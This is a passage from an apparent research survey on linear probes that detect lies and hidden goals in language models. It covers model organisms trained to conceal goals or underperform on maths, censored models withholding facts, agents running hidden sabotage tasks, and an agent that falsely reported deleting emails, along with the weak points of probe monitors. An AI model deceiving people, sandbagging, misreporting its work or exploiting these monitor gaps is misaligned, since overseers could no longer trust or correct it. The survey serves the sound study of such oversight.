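| What the probe predicts | Probe | Control | Control's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's attributes | 94% to 98% | Text classifier | 92% to 98% |
| Truth of statements on a new topic | 97% | Text classifier | 49% |
| Abilities that a misleadingly worded request calls for | 60% | Three text classifiers | 36% to 39% |
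| Whether Llama-3.3-70B will ask for clarification | 87% | Same kind of probe on a 1B model | 72% |
| Susceptibility to shortcuts in physics problems | AUROC 0.76 | Entropy of the output | AUROC 0.73 |

The third row comes from *Structured but Silent* (2026), which sorts requests by the abilities they call for. On ordinary requests, the probe on Llama 3.1 8B beat the text classifiers by 8 to 11 percentage points. On requests written to mislead, its accuracy fell from 94% to 60%, but its lead grew to more than 20 points. The original 94% evidently depended partly, but not entirely, on wording.

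Jalal-Kamali's probe predicted how Llama-3.3-70B would respond to requests that mildly conflict with its values, such as a request for a message with an unkind premise. In the small-model control, a 1B model read the same prompts but did not generate the responses. Its activations still accounted for about 60% of the 70B probe's advantage over guessing, probably because some prompts are more ambiguous than others and any competent model represents that ambiguity. The remaining advantage of about 15 points may also partly reflect a more detailed reading of the prompt rather than a decision about how to respond.

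The last row, from *Confidence Without Cause* (2026), compares the probe with the entropy of the model's output, which can be measured without access to the middle layers. The probe scored 0.033 higher, with a 95% interval for the difference from −0.074 to 0.141. The test, on 135 groups of problems, is too small to show that the two are equally good, but it gives no clear reason to prefer the probe.

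A probe's advantage after such controls can depend on the model. In Kazei's work on factual questions, a probe for whether Qwen3-1.7B would answer correctly was only 2.4 percentage points better than the best prediction from the question and its expected difficulty. For obscure facts, it was 2.5 points worse. In Llama 3.2 3B, a similar probe beat its baseline by 21 to 25 points on two standard sets of questions. For refusals, the probe's lead over predictions from the question text was 16.3 points in Gemma 2 2B but 2.2 in Llama, which was within the variation between test folds.

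Probes on the input embeddings provide a stricter control, because the model hasn't computed anything at that stage. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) applies this control to models that report on their own internal processes. A linear probe on the embeddings did as well as the models' reports, so that level of performance required no special access to those processes.

Controls can also remove too much. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe on Qwen3-14B that distinguished three types of reasoning with 100% accuracy. After the researchers removed whatever identified the source of the question, the number of options and the length of the response, accuracy fell to chance. They conclude that the probe had detected only the format. But each type of reasoning came from a single benchmark, so removing the source also removes any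 real difference between the types. To find out whether the probe had also detected the type of reasoning, researchers would need to test several types in the same format.

### Whether the model uses what the probe reads

A probe that passes these controls may still detect information the model doesn't use. Jalal-Kamali's experiment shows how to test this. The researcher computed the average difference in layer 40 activations between prompts that led Llama-3.3-70B to ask for clarification and prompts that didn't. Adding this direction during generation raised the share of clarifying questions from 40% to 86%, and subtracting it lowered the share to 0%.

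The opposite test removed the direction at all 80 layers, because later layers might otherwise reintroduce it. The number of prompts that led to a clarifying question fell from 21 of 50 to 9, and from 23 to 5 when the two halves of the data switched roles. When a random direction was removed instead, the counts were 19 and 23, even though the wording of most responses changed. The direction therefore accounts for much of the behaviour, but the model still asked some clarifying questions without it.

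Other decodable directions fail such tests. Dahiya and Blondin studied a small Pythia model at the point in training when it tended to repeat the wrong name. They found a direction that marked whether a name had appeared before, a plausible cause of the error. Subtracting it should have raised accuracy if it were the cause, but accuracy fell from 31.7% to 29.0%, and to 23.0% when they subtracted four times as much.

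*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar failure for addition. A linear probe could detect whether a digit was about to receive a carry, but pushing the activation along the probe's direction was not enough to control the answer. The intervention changed only one token at one layer, so the model may use the carry in a form this test didn't affect.

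Even a clear effect on behaviour doesn't prove that a direction represents what its name suggests. The truth probe in *Decodability is Not Causality* separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98 while Gemma-2-9B was instructed to deceive. Removing the probe's whole direction changed 18.1% of the model's answers. Removing only 16 features that both the probe and the model depended on changed 90 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False", and lowered the model's accuracy from 40% to 33%. These features seem to push the model towards saying "True" rather than represent whether a statement is true.

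Kazei's refusal direction has a similarly narrow effect. It appears to control how an answer starts rather than what the model knows. Pushing the activations far enough along this direction made Qwen3-1.7B begin nearly every answer with a phrase typical of refusals, but only about a third of those answers went on to refuse. Writing the opening phrase into the answer, without changing the activations, produced the same refusal rate. Pushing the activations the other way turned most refusals into wrong answers and left correct answers intact.

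In the secret-bit game, the mixed probe read the bit better than the ally-only probe, but adding its direction to the model's activations changed the answers less. Jayabahu tested each direction on a model instructed to deceive and measured how often it answered rivals truthfully when the bit was 1. That share ranged from 37% to 52% with the mixed probe's direction and from 16% to 93% with the ally-only direction. Jayabahu applied the same change to every trial, so the effect could simply be a bias towards answering 1.

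A swap would be more informative than a constant push. Take two trials that differ only in the secret bit, with activations $x$ and $x'$, and let $w$ be the probe's direction, scaled to length 1. Replacing only the part of $x$ that lies along $w$ gives

$$\tilde{x} = x + \left(x' \cdot w - x \cdot w\right) w$$

If the model gets the secret bit from this direction, changing the bit there from 1 to 0 should make the model tell an ally 0 and a rival 1. Changing it from 0 to 1 should make the model tell an ally 1 and a rival 0. A general bias towards one answer can't produce all four results. If nothing changes, the model may still be using another copy of the bit.

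### Forbidden concepts

A model may also represent something in order to avoid it. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (Ramnauth and Scassellati, 2026) is named after an experiment in which people told not to think of a white bear found it hard not to. Ramnauth and Scassellati gave Llama-3.1-8B prompts such as "Describe an arctic environment", followed by an instruction to include a white bear, an instruction not to mention one, or no instruction about white bears. They studied 17 concepts, including knives, passwords and self-harm, and excluded responses that used the word after the prompt had prohibited it.

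Forbidding a concept in the prompt made it far more decodable than leaving it out. At layer 4, at the positions associated with the concept, the average probe score was 0.07 when the prompt didn't mention the concept, 0.88 when it prohibited the concept, and 0.87 when it asked for it. Across the experiments, requested concepts were generally the most decodable, so the model doesn't show the stronger effect, where prohibiting an idea makes it more prominent than plainly mentioning it.

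The high score could simply reflect the words "white bear" in the prompt. To test this, the researchers also forbade concepts by description, such as "a large white mammal living in arctic regions". The score at the same layer was then 0.56. This rules out simple detection of the name, but a text classifier might also recognise the concept from the description, and the study did not include one as a baseline.

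Forbidden and requested concepts were easier to tell apart at the last token. A forbidden concept was most readable there in layers 1 to 4 and faded in deeper layers, while a requested concept stayed readable. Averaged over the whole text, the score for forbidden concepts stayed high at nearly every depth. A monitor that reads only the last token in a later layer might therefore raise fewer false alarms than one that uses the average.

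The forbidden concepts also seemed to affect the text slightly. When told not to mention self-harm, the models tended to write about crisis management and safety planning. On average, responses were closer in meaning to a forbidden concept than to one that wasn't in the prompt, but only by 0.012 on the similarity scale. Ramnauth and Scassellati didn't intervene on the internal representations, so they can't say whether those representations shaped the responses or helped the models comply.

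A probe's score can be similar whether a model is obeying a prohibition or about to break it. If a developer writes "never discuss weapons" into the system prompt, a probe for weapons may score higher in every conversation, including those about cooking. The threshold should therefore be set on harmless conversations with the same system prompt. The probe's training data should also include examples where the prompt forbids the topic and the model complies.

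### Abandoned interpretations

Models also keep traces of interpretations that turn out to be wrong. *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (Ding, 2026) studied sentences such as "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods". Up to "deer", the man seems to be hunting the deer, but the word "ran" shows that the deer is the subject of a new clause. By then the model has computed its vectors for "the deer", and it still reads them at later positions.

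Ding measured whether the abandoned reading affects the next sentence. After the fragment "While the nurse washed", how much more likely is "the baby" as the thing washed than as the start of a new clause? Let $L$ be the logarithm of those odds. A missing comma or the choice of verb could also affect $L$, so Ding compared four versions of the earlier sentence, with "hunted" or "slept" and with or without a comma after the verb:

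$$A = \left(L_{\text{hunted}} - L_{\text{slept}}\right)_{\text{no comma}} - \left(L_{\text{hunted}} - L_{\text{slept}}\right)_{\text{comma}}$$

Only "hunted" without a comma leads the model to the wrong reading. $A$ averaged 0.72 over 22 models, or roughly a doubling of the odds. That is about three quarters of the effect of a sentence in which the man hunts the deer.

Ding used activation patching in nine models to find where the effect comes from. In the version with a comma, the model reads the deer as a subject from the start. Replacing the vectors for "the deer" with those from that version removed about 63% of the effect overall and almost all of it in the two largest models, Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-70B. Replacing the vectors for "ran into the woods" left the effect intact. The later vectors contain the corrected reading, but the model still uses the original reading when it writes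 the next sentence.

Explicit corrections have the same problem. Ding gave models statements such as "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday." and asked them to confirm the day. Compared with a control in which Thursday was the day of a dinner instead, the corrected statement raised the odds of "Thursday" relative to "Monday" in eight of nine models, by a factor of about 2 to 10. Monday could still be the more likely answer, but the earlier mention of Thursday as the meeting day still influenced the prediction.

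An alarm about abandoned content is therefore not necessarily false, because the content may still affect what the model writes. The alarm is misleading if the monitor treats that content as the model's current view. A model that considers a harmful plan in its written reasoning and then rejects it may leave similar traces, though Ding tested only grammar and simple facts. A monitor that takes the highest score over all positions would keep reporting the plan after the model drops it. Comparing scores before and after the rejection would help if the probe works equally well at the later positions.

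### Four cases and the errors they cause

A probe in a middle layer can score equally high whether the model uses the information, copies it, rejects it or outweighs it with other information. A low score may mean only that the probe is in the wrong place, as a probe for the inferred bit would have been at layer 16.

| Case | Score in the middle layer | Monitoring error | Check that would reveal it |
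|---|---|---|---|
| The model uses the information, then erases it | High | A monitor at the last layer misses information that has already shaped the response | Change the information before the layer that erases it and see whether the response changes |
| Another answer outvotes it | High | The monitor predicts an answer or action that the model doesn't produce | Compare the scores of the rival answers at the output |
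| The model copies it from the prompt, or considers and rejects it | High | The monitor flags a model that complied | Compare with harmless cases that use the same prompt, and with later positions |
| The probe can't read it at the chosen layer | Low | The monitor treats a model that has the information as safe | Try other layers, positions and types of probe on known positive cases |

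## Tests of probes on models that lie or withhold what they know

Testing a lie detector requires false replies from a model that has the correct information. Researchers have obtained such replies by training models to make particular mistakes, by questioning models whose developers trained them to censor, and by instructing or pressuring models to deceive. The main difficulty is showing that the model has the correct information when it gives a false reply, because a probe can't detect information the model lacks.

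### Models that answer differently for Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) ran an early test in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned eight open models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, training a separate copy of each model on each of 12 sets of two-choice questions. Each copy learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it contained the name Bob. For example, for addition problems with Bob in the prompt, the model learned to accept sums whose first digit was one too high, such as 23 + 45 = 78. The correct answers come from the data, and the model's performance on Alice prompts shows that it can work them out.

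Mallen and colleagues trained linear probes on every layer using only Alice's prompts, then applied them to Bob's. The truth and the model's answer coincide on Alice's prompts (the perfect aliasing described earlier), so a probe could learn either. On Bob's prompts, middle-layer probes mostly kept tracking the truth, while some late-layer probes tracked Bob's answer. They therefore recommend using the earliest layer whose probe does nearly as well as the best one on the training distribution.

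The measure of success was the share of the gap between a floor and a ceiling that the probe recovers, the same calculation as Garg's. The floor comes from a last-layer probe trained to predict Bob's answers, and the ceiling from a last-layer probe trained on the truth for Alice. In the hardest test, probes were trained on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and applied to the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best method had an AUROC of 0.79, with a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, and recovered 75% of the gap. Without the jump in difficulty, it recovered 89%.

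The last layer still contained information about the correct answer. A probe trained there on correct labels for Bob's prompts had an AUROC of 0.862, compared with 0.867 for Alice's. The failures in the late layers came from the directions that some probes had learned from Alice's prompts.

Other methods needed no labels but were fragile. One searches for a direction along which a statement and its negation get opposite scores. In Mistral 7B, it recovered 67% of the gap when every prompt followed the same template and none when the researchers mixed ten or more templates. An anomaly detector did better. It learned the usual pattern of probe scores on Alice's easy questions and flagged departures from it. This separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of up to 0.95. The detector did worst on the question sets where the model had barely learned to answer differently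 for Bob, so it was not simply detecting the name.

It is debatable whether these models lie, because some of the prompts ask what Bob thinks. A model that responds with Bob's mistaken answer is arguably reporting his view correctly.

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, studied withholding more directly. They trained a model to give hints about a secret word without ever writing it. The word wasn't in the training data or the prompt, so the model had to infer it. They recovered the word with the logit lens and also with sparse autoencoders, which split an activation into many features, only a few of which are active at a time.

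### Facts that censored models withhold

Models trained for an experiment may hide information in unusually simple ways. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) instead studied models that Chinese developers had trained to censor political topics, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The main tests used Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, which often give false answers about these topics but sometimes give correct ones.

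To establish the truth, the researchers collected 20 answers to each of 90 questions from GPT-4.1 mini, an uncensored model. They kept facts that appeared in at least three answers and that another model confirmed, which left more than 1,500. They counted a reply as truthful if it scored above 50 out of 100 for honesty, mentioned more than half of the facts and contradicted none, and as untruthful if it scored 50 or lower and mentioned at most half of the facts.

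There is good evidence that the models know many of these facts. Over ten attempts at each question, the smaller model correctly stated 26% of the facts. After the researchers fine-tuned it on examples of honesty about unrelated topics, it stated 73%. The fine-tuning examples contained none of the censored facts, so the model must already have known the ones it stated.

The researchers trained the probes on pairs of instructions, one to be accurate and one to be inaccurate, as described earlier. They tried every layer and chose layer 47 of 64 in the larger model and layer 20 of 36 in the smaller one. The table compares the probes with simpler detectors.

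| Detector | Qwen3-32B: untruthful replies flagged | Qwen3-32B: truthful replies flagged | Qwen3-VL-8B: untruthful replies flagged | Qwen3-VL-8B: truthful replies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 85.7% | 43.0% | 68.7% | 3.2% |
| The same model, judging the reply as if another model wrote it | 80.9% | 8.3% | 95.5% | 29.0% |
| The same model, asked to confess | 77.6% | 27.0% | 20.5% | 51.6% |
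| GPT-4.1 mini | 89.8% | 6.1% | 99.1% | 6.5% |

Balanced accuracy averages the share of untruthful replies flagged and the share of truthful replies passed. The probes scored 71.3% on the larger model and 82.7% on the smaller one, while the models scored 86.3% and 83.2% respectively when judging their own replies. Asking a model to judge its own reply could therefore also reveal the information that the probes read, although a probe takes less compute because the model doesn't have to write a judgement.

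The 43% is more worrying for monitoring, because the researchers had set the threshold so that the probe would flag 1% of ordinary chat replies. A threshold that works for everyday conversation can therefore fail badly on the topics where a monitor matters most. The probe may partly detect politically sensitive material, which ordinary chat seldom contains.

### Probes for strategic deception

The best-known deception probe comes from Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. They trained it with the same kind of paired instructions and read layer 22 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. They tested it in scenarios where the model played deceptive characters, concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed on a safety evaluation. GPT-4o judged whether each reply was deceptive. The probe's AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999.

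Casademunt and colleagues repeated the role-playing test, got an AUROC of 0.963, and caught 86.7% of deceptive replies at a threshold meant to flag 1% of ordinary ones. In another replication, *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found that the original code set this threshold incorrectly. After they corrected it, the share of deceptive replies caught fell from 96% to 73.2%.

The probe scores each reply by averaging over its tokens, but the code set the threshold from individual tokens pooled across all the replies. Suppose 97 harmless replies have 300 low-scoring tokens each, and three others have 10 high-scoring tokens each. The three short replies contain 0.1% of the tokens, so a threshold that 1% of tokens exceed is lower than their scores. The probe then flags at least 3% of the harmless replies instead of 1%. Cooney and colleagues don't say whether short replies caused the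 difference they found.

**Different kinds of deception.** A probe that works in these scenarios may not work in others. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* tested instruction-pair probes on Gemma 2 9B with ten sets of replies. Some came from the scenarios of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, and others from benchmarks in which the model first answers a neutral question, to establish what it believes, and is then given a reason to lie.

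With the standard instructions, the average AUROC was 0.689. On one set, where models came under pressure to contradict facts they knew, it was 0.374, which is worse than guessing. The researchers then wrote 57 new pairs of instructions. Of these, 23 came from a list of deception types such as bluffing, concealment and partial truth, with a few harmless behaviours as controls. The best single probe raised the average to 0.721. Choosing the best probe from the list separately for each set raised the average to 0.797. On the set about known facts, a pair about dishonesty under pressure raised the AUROC to 0.697.

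The 0.797 is optimistic because the researchers used each test's answers to pick the best-scoring probe for that test, and with 23 candidates, some would do well by luck. Experiments on synthetic data gave some support to matching probes to types of deception, since probes matched in advance often beat the standard one. A company that monitors for concealment would still have to guess how a real model might conceal things.

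The probes fell short even though the model contained the information they needed. Probes trained instead on part of a test set and tested on the rest had an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets. Some of that may come from quirks of each set, but a linear probe using the right direction could separate the deceptive and honest replies almost perfectly.

In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) looked for the part of a probe that works in new settings. They trained probes on activations from layer 15 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, using the role-playing scenario, and tested them on the other scenarios. GPT-4o again labeled the replies, and the researchers left out ambiguous ones.

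They first computed principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. They then searched the top 100 for a small subset on which a probe trained only on role-playing would do well in another scenario. They needed only 8 to 15 components on average, but they used labels from the other scenario to choose them, so the results are an upper bound.

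| Test scenario | Probe on the full activation | Components chosen by a language model | Components chosen with test labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on an insider trade | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Deliberate underperformance | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

The middle column shows the results achievable without labels from the new scenario. A language model looked at the examples that scored highest and lowest on each component, described how they differed, and rated how likely that difference was to matter elsewhere. The 19 components with the top rating closed 78% of the gap in the first scenario and 25% in the second. A third scenario, in which the model confirms or denies the trade when questioned, was uninformative because the ordinary probe already reached 0.874.

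The components that the original probe weighted most heavily transferred no better than the full activation. Yoo and Skapars suggest that those components encode surface features of the role-playing data, while the ones that transfer encode the contrast more abstractly. They didn't remove any components while the model was running, so these descriptions are interpretations. The experiment also used only one source of training data, so it is hard to know whether the same components would help a probe trained on other data.

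### Models trained to conceal a goal

All these deception tests put the reason to lie in the prompt. A more dangerous model might acquire a goal during training and conceal it without being told to. Researchers imitate this with model organisms, which are models they train to have a particular fault.

A model organism's false reply isn't necessarily a lie. A model trained to claim that the sky is green may come to believe it, or may produce the words by reflex. Cooney and colleagues, from the UK's AI Security Institute, surveyed seven families of open model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. Self-reports from Llama 3.3 70B, a popular base model, are also unreliable. When asked about four hidden behaviours it had never been trained to have, it confessed in 17.5% to 20% of cases, compared with at most 2.5% for two newer Qwen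 models.

They therefore built 13 model organisms from Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, which both write out their reasoning before replying. One kind believes that the user is a woman and uses this when translating into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. Others invent citations or deliberately fail at maths. The researchers kept only replies where the written reasoning showed the hidden belief. They also tested whether the belief affected new tasks. The maths models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of unfamiliar maths questions, and the gender models built on Qwen 3.6 acted on the trained gender in 78% of new situations.

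Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors on these models and on ordinary models prompted to lie. Two are probes that each read one layer, chosen using separate validation data. The Apollo probe follows the method of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, and the Did-You-Lie probe reads the model's activation as it answers a follow-up question about whether it lied. The third detector uses the probabilities of the model's answers to 50 unrelated questions, and the fourth is a language model that reads the tested model's reasoning and reply.

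| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, hidden goals | AUROC, hidden goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

The judge that read the reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on hidden goals. It had an advantage because the researchers had selected replies whose reasoning revealed the belief.

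The last two columns show that the Apollo probe failed partly because of its threshold. It ranked lies above honest replies three times out of four, but at the threshold set on ordinary chat it did little better than guessing.

The two probes also seem to have failed for different reasons. When the researchers put the gender belief into a prompt instead of training it into the model, the Apollo probe still had a balanced accuracy of 0.5, so it detected this kind of lie no better than chance. The Did-You-Lie probe reached 0.85, which suggests that training made the lie harder for that probe to detect.

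In tests on 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, all four detectors were better at identifying prompted lies in more capable models. Nobody has shown the same trend for hidden goals. Cooney and colleagues conclude that such detectors may contribute to a wider audit but cannot support a confident claim about what a model believes.

### Training probes on 163,016 transcripts

A much larger effort, published in October 2026, had better results on many of the same models. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, aimed to detect knowing falsehoods, which are replies that assert something the model believes to be false. They accept three kinds of evidence for the belief:

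1. The conversation clearly establishes the fact, for example in the result of a tool the model used.
2. The model gives the opposite answer when the researchers remove the pressure to lie.
3. The model's training could succeed only if it absorbed the fact.

A falsehood is contextual if the evidence against it is in the conversation, as when a tool reports that a test failed and the model tells the user that it passed. Anyone with the full transcript can spot it. Otherwise the falsehood is introspective. For example, if a model falsely denies having a hidden goal, the transcript alone doesn't show that the denial is false. Neither category covers a model that withholds a fact or says something true but misleading.

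Contextual examples are much easier to collect, because the label doesn't depend on which model reads them. The FIBS dataset contains 163,016 such transcripts from 28 sources, and half of them include a falsehood. About three quarters are existing conversations with an added question, such as "Did you answer accurately?", and the reply "Yes" or "No". "Yes" is true if the earlier answer was honest and false if it was dishonest, and the reverse holds for "No".

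This arrangement removes two shortcuts. A probe that detects only whether the first answer was false, or only the word "No", gets half of these examples wrong. To do better, it has to combine the two. The researchers estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong. Only 5.5% of the transcripts contain written reasoning, which is a weakness for current use.

The probes read six layers, from 30% to 90% of the network's depth, over the last question and reply. The simplest version averages six linear probes, and a second averages six small neural networks. The other two combine all six layers and many tokens. One measures how activations vary together, and the other, the axial probe, uses a small transformer. On held-out FIBS data from Qwen3.5-397B, the linear probes averaged an AUROC of 0.925 and the axial probe reached 0.998.

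To use a probe on a new conversation, the researchers usually add a question about honesty and fill in both possible replies. If $f$ is the probe's output, the score is

$$c = f(\text{reply that denies lying}) - f(\text{reply that admits lying})$$

$c$ should be high if the model lied, because the denial is then false and the admission is true, and low if the model was honest. Anything that raises both outputs equally, such as a suspicious topic, cancels out.

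**Agents with a hidden task.** The first major test used agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps with software tools. In some runs, the researchers also instructed the agent to pursue a hidden task that the user hadn't requested. A language model marked the step where work on the hidden task began. That step and all later ones counted as sabotage. All other steps, including those in honest runs, counted as harmless.

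On the SHADE-Arena benchmark, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best text monitor that read only the agent's actions. On a second benchmark, BashArena, the scores were 0.980 and 0.976. These gaps are small, and the probes led in SHADE-Arena AUROC on only two of the three largest models. The gap was larger at a 1% false-positive rate, where the best probe on Qwen3.5-397B caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage steps than Kimi K3, a large open model used as a text monitor. The researchers set each detector's threshold on the same steps they tested it on, which makes all of the detectors look better than they are.

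The comparison also favours probes because the text monitors saw neither the agent's reasoning nor its system prompt, while the probes read the activations of a model that had received its instructions. A probe could have done well by recognising those instructions. The harmless steps at the start of sabotage runs partly guard against this, because the agent has its instructions there too and an alarm would count as false. For BashArena, the researchers also had to ask specifically about a hidden side task, since vaguer questions caused false alarms in its long runs, and someone who doesn't know what to look for may not find the right question.

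Probe performance on SHADE-Arena kept improving with more training data, up to the full training set. Nearly every kind of probe also did better on larger models.

Hollinsworth and colleagues tested whether probes trained mainly on contextual falsehoods could detect introspective ones, where the transcript doesn't reveal what the model believes. In one test, a model gave the same answer to a multiple-choice question ten times out of ten. The researchers then added a hint towards another answer and kept the replies that followed the hint without mentioning it. In Qwen3.5-9B and larger models, the axial probe separated these replies from honest ones almost perfectly.

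Another test used the 90 political questions of Casademunt and colleagues. All four probes had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. These scores aren't directly comparable with the earlier 71% and 83%, which measure accuracy at a fixed threshold. This test was also easier because it kept only replies that a judge rated as almost certainly false or almost certainly truthful.

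The most informative test used pairs of models that both denied having a particular hidden goal. The researchers had trained only one model in each pair to have the goal, so its denial was a lie and the other's was honest. They removed the written reasoning, which left transcripts with the same structure, so a monitor that reads only the text would have no basis for telling the two apart. The axial probe distinguished them with an AUROC of 0.995, and at the chosen threshold it flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials.

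Since the two models have different weights, a probe might respond to some difference between them that has nothing to do with lying. A second comparison avoids this by staying within one model and asking it about goals it has and goals it doesn't have. The results for eight models, all based on Qwen3.6-27B, were uneven:

| What the model conceals | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Five other goals, including one to promote a fictional company | 0.904 to 0.997 |
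| That it believes the user is male | 0.83 |
| That it believes the user is female | 0.81 |
| That it deliberately fails at maths | 0.63 |

The second comparison has the opposite weakness, because questions about goals the model has differ in content from questions about goals it lacks. Neither weakness explains both results, so together the results are strong evidence that the probe detects something about the model's own goals.

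Seven of these eight models came from Cooney and colleagues, whose best probes had a median AUROC of 0.75 on their full set. The new probes were trained on more varied data, read more layers and used a score that compares two replies. It is unclear how much each change contributed, and probe size may not have been decisive. A simple baseline used only the model's output probabilities for admitting and denying the lie after the follow-up question. Its median AUROC over the eight models was 0.913, slightly above the axial probe's 0.908. The models still denied their goals, but lying shifted these probabilities enough that the lie could be detected without reading any middle layer.

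Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the probe may be right about the maths model because, when the conversation contains no maths, the model may not believe that it underperforms. After they added an example of the hidden behaviour to the conversation, the AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. That fits their explanation, but the example also supplies evidence that the denial is false, which makes the case contextual and so closer to what the probe learned in training.

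The model that promotes a fictional company shows a similar limit. It has this goal only when the system prompt describes the user as a business customer. The probe separated true from false denials with an AUROC of 0.997 for business customers, but it caught only 2% of the model's denials of the goal for customers on the free plan. The researchers suggest that the model adopts a different persona for free-plan customers, one that in some sense believes it has no such goal. An auditor who tested the model only as a free-plan customer would probably miss the goal, even with an excellent probe.

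### Middle layers and late layers

These experiments give less support to the middle layers than one might expect, because few of them compared layers directly.

| Study | Model | Layers read | What it shows about depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mallen and colleagues | Eight models, 410M to 12B | Every layer | Middle layers transferred to Bob's prompts more reliably than late ones |
| Casademunt and colleagues | Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-VL-8B | 47 of 64 and 20 of 36 | The chosen layers were at about 73% and 56% of the depth |
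| *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* | Gemma 2 9B | 20, 25 and 31 of 42 | The choice of layer explained 2.7% of the variation in scores |
| Yoo and Skapars | Llama-3.1-8B | 15 of 32 | Nothing, because they read only one layer |
| Cooney and colleagues | Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B | One per probe, chosen on validation data | No comparison of middle and late layers |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues | Nine models, from Qwen3.5-2B to Kimi K3, and eight with hidden goals | Six, from 30% to 90% of the depth | They combined the layers and did not rank them |

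In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, the wording of the training instructions explained 70.6% of the variation on Gemma, far more than the choice of layer. A replication on Llama 3.3 70B gave 71.0% for wording and 5.8% for layer. But the three Gemma layers all lie between 48% and 74% of the model's depth, so the Gemma result can't show what happens near the output.

The evidence for using middle layers therefore comes mainly from the 2023 models, and even in those models a last-layer probe could recover the truth if it was trained on the right labels. If there are no labelled lies to train on, the practical advantage of middle layers is that a probe trained on honest replies seems less likely to switch from tracking the truth to tracking the output.

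### High scores and low catch rates

A detector can have a high AUROC and still miss most lies at a usable threshold. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave nine models everyday tasks such as returning a purchase or clearing an inbox, with 477 variants that put the model under some kind of pressure. In one case, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its query quota without deleting anything, then reported that it had deleted every eligible email thread. A language model compared each report with the record of what the agent had seen and done. It classified 24.8% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs as deceptive and none of Claude Opus 5's.

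The researchers then trained a linear probe to detect false claims. The probe read activations from layer 27 of GLM-4.7-Flash, a separate open model, while that model processed transcripts from Gemini models. This makes it closer to a text monitor than to a probe of Gemini's own activations, since GLM had access only to the transcripts. The test contained 37 runs with false claims and 295 without.

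The AUROC was 0.979, but the catch rate varied enormously with the threshold:

| False-positive rate | Runs with false claims caught |
|---|---|
| 1% | 7 of 37 (18.9%) |
| 2% | 21 of 37 (56.8%) |
| 5% | 37 of 37 (100%) |

AUROC is the area under the curve of catch rate against false-positive rate, and false-positive rates below 1% cover only a hundredth of the curve's width. Joining the three points above with straight lines gives an area of about 0.978, so a detector can miss four fifths of the lies at a strict threshold and still have nearly the same AUROC as this probe. The catch rates are also imprecise because there were only 37 positive runs.

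The false-positive rates are less strict than they look, because they count single turns while the catch rates count whole runs. Runs averaged 16 turns. If each harmless turn had an independent 1% chance of raising an alarm, the share of harmless runs with at least one alarm would be

$$1 - 0.99^{16} \approx 0.15$$

At 5% per turn, it would be 56%. Turns in a real run are not independent, so the true figures are probably lower, but they could still be well above the rates in the table.

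### How many alarms are real

Even a detector with good error rates produces mostly false alarms if lies are rare. Take the probe from the test with two models and the same denial, which caught 94% of lies and flagged 3% of honest replies, and suppose that one reply in 1,000 is a lie. In a million replies:

| | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Lies | 1,000 | 940 |
| Honest replies | 999,000 | 29,970 |
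| All replies | 1,000,000 | 30,910 |

The share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{0.94 \times 0.001}{0.94 \times 0.001 + 0.03 \times 0.999} = \frac{940}{30{,}910} \approx 3\%$$

The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on how common lies are. If a quarter of replies were lies, roughly the rate for Gemini 3.1 Pro under pressure, about 91% of alarms from the same probe would be real. Tests with equal numbers of lies and honest replies are therefore a poor guide to the share of real alarms in ordinary use.

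If one reply in 1,000 is a lie and the probe still catches 94% of lies, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09% for half the alarms to be real. None of these experiments measured a false-positive rate that low. Measuring it takes many honest replies, because a rate of 0.09% produces fewer than one false alarm per 1,000 of them. Using a stricter threshold to reduce false alarms would also catch fewer lies.

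A probe can still be useful as a first filter even if only 3% of its alarms are real. It leaves about 31,000 replies to check instead of a million, and lies are 30 times as common among them as in the whole set. If a second detector with the same error rates checked these replies and made its mistakes independently, it would flag 884 of the 940 lies and 899 of the 29,970 false alarms, so about half of the replies flagged by both would be lies. If both detectors react to the same misleading features, such as a sensitive topic, the second will remove far fewer false alarms.

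## Reading the internal states of deployed models

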